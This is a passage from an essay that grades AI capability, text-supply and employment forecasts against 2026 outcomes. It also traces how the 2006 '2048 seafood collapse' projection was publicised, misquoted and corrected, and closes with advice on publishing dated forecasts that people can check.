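In May 2025 Axios reported Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The most quoted wording is a journalist's paraphrase. In an interview that July, Alex Kantrowitz put the claim to Amodei as "wipe out half of entry level white collar jobs", according to a transcript in The Singju Post (2025). The forecast window runs from May 2026 to May 2030, and only its start has passed.

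US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The early end of the window has passed without anything like the rise in the warning. But unemployment is an imprecise measure of entry-level work. Graduates who can't find office jobs don't count as unemployed if they take jobs in shops or return to university without looking for work.

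Layoffs are a more direct measure. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The count depends on what employers report, and they may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway or not mention it when it was a cause. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its trend, but those jobs mostly go to people other than those laid off.

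Neither figure includes jobs that companies never created. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US looked for those jobs in a November 2026 report, which Axios described in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. The researchers attributed the gap to hires that companies never made, and named AI as a possible cause.

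If so, most of the effect won't show up in layoffs. Even if every layoff in Goldman's count had been from a white-collar job, the total would be only 14% of the gap. But the gap of 1.5 million assumes that a trend from before the pandemic would have continued, so it is too high if office hiring would have slowed anyway. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on that trend, but it includes losses from every cause and doesn't separate entry-level jobs from senior ones.

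These figures fit both the start of the change Amodei described and an ordinary slump in office hiring. To tell the two apart, researchers could compare entry-level hiring in occupations where AI does much of the work with entry-level hiring in similar occupations where it does little. A widening difference would be better evidence for his warning than a rise in unemployment alone. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they have been right.

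### The results side by side

The table lists forecasts of AI capability, text supply and economic effects. A forecast that is not yet due gets a provisional direction only if there is a measurement to compare it with.

| Claim | Made | Due | Result | Error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025: 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | 2022 | 2025 | Achieved in July 2025 | Too late |
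| AI solves a problem like a Millennium Prize problem (survey median) | December 2024 | About 2054 | Solved in September 2026 | Too late, by about 28 years |
| Month-long software tasks (METR's line) | 2025 | Mid-2029 | Horizon six times the line's value in November 2026 | Too late so far |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified (AI 2027) | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | 74.5%; still 81% at year's end | Too early, by more than six months |
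| 80% horizon of three working weeks (AI 2027's model) | April 2025 | End of 2026 | Roughly 8 hours in November | Too early, by about a year |
| 32% on FrontierMath (Todd) | August 2025 | End of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 | Too late, by at least a year |
| 24-hour horizon (Cotra) | January 2026 | End of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | Too late |
| Nobel-level models in many fields (Amodei) | March 2025 | March 2027 to March 2029 | Not due | – |
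| High-quality text runs out | 2022 | Before 2026 | Not exhausted, on later estimates | Too early |
| Public text runs out | 2024 | 2028 (range 2026–2032) | Not due | – |
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Probably not reached even at Anthropic by October | Too early |
| $38 billion yearly revenue rate for the largest AI company (AI 2027) | April 2025 | September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too late |
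| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go (Amodei) | May 2025 | May 2026 to May 2030 | Unemployment 4.0%; cause of weak office hiring disputed | Open |

AI capabilities have mostly arrived earlier than panels, surveys and METR's long-run trend line predicted. AI 2027's capability dates were more often too early, because it assumed that growth would keep speeding up. Economic forecasts have also erred in both directions. Revenue has grown faster than even AI 2027 predicted, while the boldest forecasts about work were either too early or are still unresolved. Companies can buy AI faster than they can reorganise their work around it.

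The split predates the current models. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, published an analysis of forecasts from a tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Revenue has since become an exception.

### Which forecasts get scored

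A reader who knew only the famous forecasts would come to a different conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August, 5 of its 12 had come due, and only one had come true, the olympiad gold medal that the tournament's superforecasters had considered very unlikely. The other four, all dated too early, were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that agents would join the workforce that year.

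The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, scores all its own predictions, famous or not. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong, a success rate of 48%. The ledger's success rate is 20%, but its five forecasts are too few to establish a difference. If famous forecasts came true 48% of the time, a set of five would have at most one success about 21% of the time. Neither rate is a good measure of skill without the stated probabilities, because forecasters can raise their success rate by making safer predictions.

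Early dates get more publicity even when forecasters as a group are unbiased. Suppose 20 people forecast the same event, their errors average zero, and the typical error is three years. The earliest of the 20 dates will be about 5.6 years too early on average. If newspapers report only that date because it is the most alarming, readers will conclude that forecasters always expect things too soon.

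Deadlines create the opposite bias. A forecast for 2054 can be scored before that year only if the event happens first, which would show that the date was too late. Long-range forecasts that will prove too early are therefore still missing from the table, while short-range ones, such as the forecast about code, can fail within months. Scoring every forecast in a registered set after all the deadlines have passed avoids both biases, but for the 2022 tournament's remaining questions that will take decades.

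Many of the recent errors, including those of Todd, Cotra and the forecasting panel, came from missing the same acceleration, so together they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent errors would. A forecaster who now corrects for past caution by assuming that the 3.6-month doubling time will continue would overestimate progress if it returned to METR's long-run rate.

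## How a date is publicised, quoted and corrected

Most people heard about the 2048 projection from the news, and much of that coverage began with a press release. The ocean conservation group SeaWeb issued *Accelerating Loss of Ocean Species Threatens Human Well-Being* (2006) the day before the paper appeared. VIMS, a research institute where a co-author of the paper worked, posted the release with the subheading "Current trend projects collapse of all currently fished seafoods before 2050". The release's figure showed past collapses as points and extended them to 2050 with a solid line.

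The release changed the paper's date from 2048 to 2050, which was vaguer and probably wiser. It also defined collapse as "90% depletion", which most readers would take to mean that nine-tenths of the fish had gone. The paper's figures were for catches, so the confusion between landings and living fish began with the release, before any news coverage.

The release also shifted the emphasis towards the date and away from the paper's main subject, the services that ecosystems provide to people. Going by the word frequencies Branch published, the paper and the release each mention the date about twice, but the release is less than half as long. The word "services" appears 27 times in the paper and once in the release.

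Reporters from the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *Seattle Times* and other outlets questioned the researchers by teleconference before publication. Dalhousie University's *Worldwide exposure* (2006) counted 187 media outlets that had covered the story within three weeks. The US comedy programme *Saturday Night Live* also mentioned it.

### The misdirected email

Worm accidentally sent the *Seattle Times* a note meant for colleagues, in which he wrote that the projection could act as a "news hook to get people's attention". The newspaper quoted the note on 3 November. According to the extracts in *Is article in the journal Science "mind-boggling stupid"?* (2006), he thought nobody cared about marine biodiversity because there had seemed to be "no clear end in sight". He capitalised the "if" in "if the current trend continues".

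The email shows that Worm valued the date for its publicity, but not that he doubted it. When the newspaper asked him, he said that the projection was accurate and that he was very confident the trend could lead to a global collapse. He added that the projection described an average fishery of the future and that some could end up well above the average. That is hard to reconcile with the calculation, which reaches 2048 by setting the collapsed share to 100% and so leaves no fishery above the collapse threshold.

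Hilborn told the same newspaper that the projection was "just mind-boggling stupid". In the longer extract printed in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Some Call It ‘Mind-Boggling Stupid’; Science Calls it ‘Peer-Reviewed’* (2006), he said that he was worried about some regions, such as Africa, but that other regions had worked out how to manage fishing. The following week, his university's website quoted him calling the prediction "alarmist and unfounded".

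The website also printed comments from a lecture Hilborn had given in May, before the paper came out. He objected to comparing the world's fisheries to the *Titanic* and preferred to compare them to a fleet of ships under different captains, some of which had hit the iceberg while others had avoided it. He said about 30% of US stocks were overfished and yielded about half of what they could, so the country was losing about 15% of its potential catch. Worm had just told the *Seattle Times* that some fisheries would do much better than average, so the two men were closer on that point than their language suggested.

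### From collapsed catches to empty seas

National Geographic covered the paper under a typical headline, *Seafood May Be Gone by 2048, Study Says* (Roach, 2006). The table traces the claim from the paper to the 2021 film *Seaspiracy*.

| Version | Date | Event | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, 2006 | 2048, or mid-century | Catch below 10% of its record for everything now fished | The trend continues |
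| Press release | 2050 | Collapse, meaning "90% depletion" | The current trend continues |
| National Geographic | 2048 | Seafood may disappear | Unless humans act now |
| Nature News | 2048 | All seafood could be gone | People don't change how they treat the oceans |
| Dalhousie University | 2050 | Most wild seafood faces collapse | Current trends continue |
| *Seaspiracy*, 2021 | 2048 | "Virtually empty oceans" | Current fishing trends continue |

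Every version included the condition, though often not in the headline, but the definition of collapse was dropped. A fishery with a record catch of 200,000 tonnes counts as collapsed when it lands 18,000, even though those 18,000 tonnes still reach the shops. The National Geographic article also said that little or no seafood would be available for sustainable harvest "in 30 years", or around 2036, twelve years before the date in its headline.

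Some of the stronger wording came from the researchers themselves. Worm told Nature News "That's the end of the line" and predicted that people would most likely be unable to eat their favourite seafood, whatever it was (Ledford, 2006, *Sayonara, sushi*). His co-author Steve Palumbi said in the press release that without fundamental changes in management, this would be the last century of wild seafood. Neither statement follows from their paper's definition of collapse.

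### Who cited the date

Scientific papers treated the date differently than newspapers did. In July 2012 Branch used a citation database to find 664 papers that cited the 2006 paper. He extracted the words around every citation and recorded whether they mentioned the date, fisheries collapse in general, or the link between biodiversity and what ecosystems provide. General collapse and the biodiversity link each appeared in about 40% of the papers, far more often than the date.

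| Citing papers | Mentioned the date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73 of 664 | 11% |
| With an author of the 2006 paper | 1 of 55 | 2% |
| Without one | 72 of 609 | 12% |
| One author | 27 of 95 | 28% |
| Ten or more authors | 1 of 57 | 2% |

If the original authors had mentioned the date as often as everyone else, it would have appeared in six or seven of their 55 papers. The date was also more common in papers published soon after 2006, in journals with little influence, and in fields far from ecology, such as business, religion and nutrition. Branch concluded that researchers who knew more about the controversy were less likely to repeat the date.

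Branch was one of the critics. He had published a rebuttal in 2008, then joined Worm and Hilborn for the 2009 reanalysis. But his result is rather favourable to Worm's group, since it shows that they had not kept promoting the date. He also published all the citation texts so that others could check his classification.

His explanation is less certain than his counts. Ecologists may cite the paper for its findings on biodiversity because that is their subject, whether or not they have heard of the dispute. He also tested each characteristic separately, so the low rate among the original authors could partly reflect how many co-authors they had. He counted every mention the same way, whether the citing paper accepted the date or disputed it.

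Branch found that the date was four times as frequent in the citing passages as in the original paper, and took this as some evidence that the press release had influenced scientists. But researchers who sum up a paper in one sentence usually choose a striking result, with or without a press release. Branch also cites an earlier analysis, which found that the published rebuttals had almost no effect on how often scientists cited the paper or what they took from it.

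### The date returns in 2021

*Seaspiracy*, a Netflix documentary about the fishing industry, brought the date to a new audience fifteen years after the paper and twelve years after the joint reanalysis. Ali Tabrizi, its director and narrator, based his warning of empty oceans on the 2006 paper and referred to a *New York Times* article from the same year.

Worm told the BBC's fact-checkers, in an article carried by RNZ as *Fact check on Netflix's Seaspiracy film about fishing damaging oceans* (2021), that most of the data behind the 2048 projection were almost 20 years old and that many regions had since made increasing efforts to rebuild their fish populations. This was a reason not to use the projection in 2021, but he did not say that it had been wrong in 2006. Michael Melnychuk, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, did say so, calling it an "unrealistic extrapolation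 way beyond the bounds of available data".

The news site ScienceAlert reported that seven of eight experts thought it "extremely unlikely" that the oceans would be empty of fish by 2048. Their answers contradict the film's claim but are barely relevant to the paper's, which was about catches.

Corrections can introduce their own errors. Sustainable Fisheries UW, which wants people to stop citing the projection, says that the press release stressed "all fish gone by 2048". SeaWeb's release contains neither that phrase nor that year.

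Tabrizi defended the claim in Plant Based News' *Will The Oceans Be Empty By 2048?*. He called the date speculation with a margin of error and asked, "So who cares if it's 2048, 2050, or 2051?" He cared that fish populations were declining overall. But the main objection was that the date depended on the choice of curve and data, not that it might be off by three years. Fitting a straight line instead of a power curve to the same catch data gave a date 66 years later, and estimates of living fish gave no date.

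### The year in the title of AI 2027

*AI 2027* has a year in its title. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the forecasters had wanted to play a scenario all the way through because they knew of no good examples. A story needs one sequence of events, with one date for each, so it can't show how uncertain its authors are.

AI 2027 was named for the year its writers considered most likely, which statisticians call the *mode*. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. When many possible dates lie far in the future, the median comes later than the mode. Lifland's overall median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when the scenario came out, three years after the year in the title.

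The forecasters then revised their dates several times, in both directions.

| When | Forecaster | Event | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, after titotal's critique | Lifland, time-horizon method only | Superhuman coder | August 2027 to November 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | The group | Automated coder | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | The group | Superhuman AI researcher | All now expected it in 2027 |

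Much of the press coverage came in January 2026, after the group had released a new model with later dates. A *Guardian* story, reprinted as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which appears to be a repost of a story from the business magazine *Inc*, said that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027 and was now going back on that prediction, although in the scenario superintelligence does not arrive until the end of 2027.

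The group replied on 27 January with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which objected that the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared the mode of the old forecast with a median from the new model. That comparison is misleading because the mode and median of a single forecast can be different years.

| Year the event happens | First forecast | Revised forecast |
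|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 5% |
| 2027 | 25% | 15% |
| 2028 | 20% | 18% |
| 2029 | 10% | 14% |
| 2030 or later, at most 10% in any year | 35% | 48% |

The first forecast has its mode in 2027 and its median in 2028. The revised forecast moves both one year later, to 2028 and 2029. A journalist who compares the old mode with the new median will report a delay of two years. Comparing the mode with the median would show a delay of one year even if the forecaster had changed nothing.

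The group accepted part of the blame, calling the comparison "wrong, but tricky" because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The same four newspapers had also attributed the dates on the group's forecasting website to Kokotajlo, but the site was using Lifland's estimates by default, as the group explained in a corner of the page. After the articles appeared, the group made Kokotajlo's estimates the default.

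About two months later the group moved its dates earlier again, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Anyone who had read only the January headlines would still have thought the forecasters were moving to later dates. By November they expected a superhuman AI researcher in the year named in the original title, though the scenario's dates for coding and superintelligence are for different events from that one.

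### What a memorable year gains and costs

A year gets attention that a general warning does not, as Worm recognised in his email. Michael Hirschfield, chief scientist of the conservation group Oceana, used the coverage of the 2006 paper to argue against the roughly $20 billion a year that governments spent on harmful fishing subsidies, according to HeraldNet's *Seafood may disappear by 2048, scientists say*. *AI 2027* also reached far more people than technical forecasts usually do. Its authors reported that almost a million people visited its web page within a few weeks.

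Attention also attracts critics, which can improve the research. Smith, Baron and colleagues (2013), in *COMPASS*, describe how the outrage over "the end of seafood by 2048" eventually led the opposing camps to work together. COMPASS helps scientists reach the press, so it has an interest in seeing the episode favourably. Still, Worm and Hilborn began to cooperate after debating the paper on the radio, and a radio station probably would not have invited them to discuss 32 experiments on species diversity.

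The best argument for giving a date is that people can check it, unlike a general warning that fisheries are in trouble. But they can check it only if they keep the definition of collapse that came with it. The phrase "virtually empty oceans" has no threshold, and someone who doesn't care whether the year is 2048 or 2051 is unlikely to accept a count of fisheries as a test.

People also keep repeating a memorable year after the evidence for it has weakened. The 2021 film could use a newspaper article from 2006, but the joint reanalysis of 2009 gave no date to replace the original one. The reanalysis found that many stocks were depleted but that fishing pressure was falling in some places, which is harder to fit into a sentence of narration.

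The publicity can damage trust in other research too. On the day the paper came out, the National Center for Public Policy Research, a US campaign group, used Worm's email to cast doubt on climate science. *On Fisheries and Science in the Headlines* (2006), a blog post sympathetic to the cause, judged the extrapolation too poor to endorse the headline claim.

These costs come mostly from publishing a bare year. Forecasters can avoid many of them and still give a date.

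### Publishing a date that people can check

Baron (2010), COMPASS's lead trainer, warns scientists in the manual *Escape From the Ivory Tower* that journalists will use only one or two numbers from a study. An interval is two numbers, so if the publisher also gives a single year, reporters will probably keep the year and drop the interval. It is therefore safer to put only the interval in the headline and first sentence.

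The 2006 paper gave no interval, but the spread between two reasonable curves could have served as a rough one. Baron also advises scientists to anticipate likely misinterpretations, and the most likely one here was that "collapse" meant no more fish. A press release could have addressed both problems in one sentence: "If fleets keep fishing as they do now, catches of every species they target could fall below a tenth of their record highs some time between 2048 and 2114." Fewer newspapers would have printed that, but the 66-year range would have shown readers how uncertain the timing was.

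The condition on a forecast should name something measurable every year, such as the exploitation rate, instead of "current trends". An AI forecast might name a growth rate in computing power or a limit on how long companies pause development.

A dated log of revisions makes it harder to misreport a change. The AI Futures Project publishes its updates, corrections and grades as dated posts, and Lifland and colleagues said in August that they intended to keep updating regularly as evidence came in. However, readers have to open several posts to reconstruct the history, and the event being forecast has changed twice. A single table would be more useful. It should keep old entries and list each forecaster's median, mode and interval, the definition of the event, and the reason for each change.

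New readers arrive at the original publication, so it also needs a link to the log. AI Futures Project added a note to the top of its January post directing readers to its April update. Updates in August and November then superseded the April one, so a link to a page that always shows the latest forecast would work better.

Anyone who publishes a dated forecast should also state in advance what result would count against it. The power curve puts 48% of fisheries in collapse by 2016, while a straight line from the observed 29% in 2003 to 100% in 2114 gives 37%. Worm's group could have announced that a share below 43%, measured by the same rule in the same regions, would mean the power curve was probably wrong. Choosing the test in 2006 would also have settled whether the claim concerned every fishery or, as Worm told the *Seattle Times*, an average one.

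AI Futures Project did something similar in January 2026, when it invited people to predict the year's benchmark scores, company revenues, public opinion and AI's effect on programmers' speed. It could do the same for the superhuman AI researcher it expects in 2027. The definition of that milestone depends on whether a company would rather have AI researchers than the best human ones. Outsiders can't observe that preference, so the group would need to name who will judge and from what evidence. It would also need to decide now whether a delay like Anthropic's six-week postponement counts as a substantial slowdown, because if it waits until 2028, any pause in the meantime could be used to excuse a missed date.
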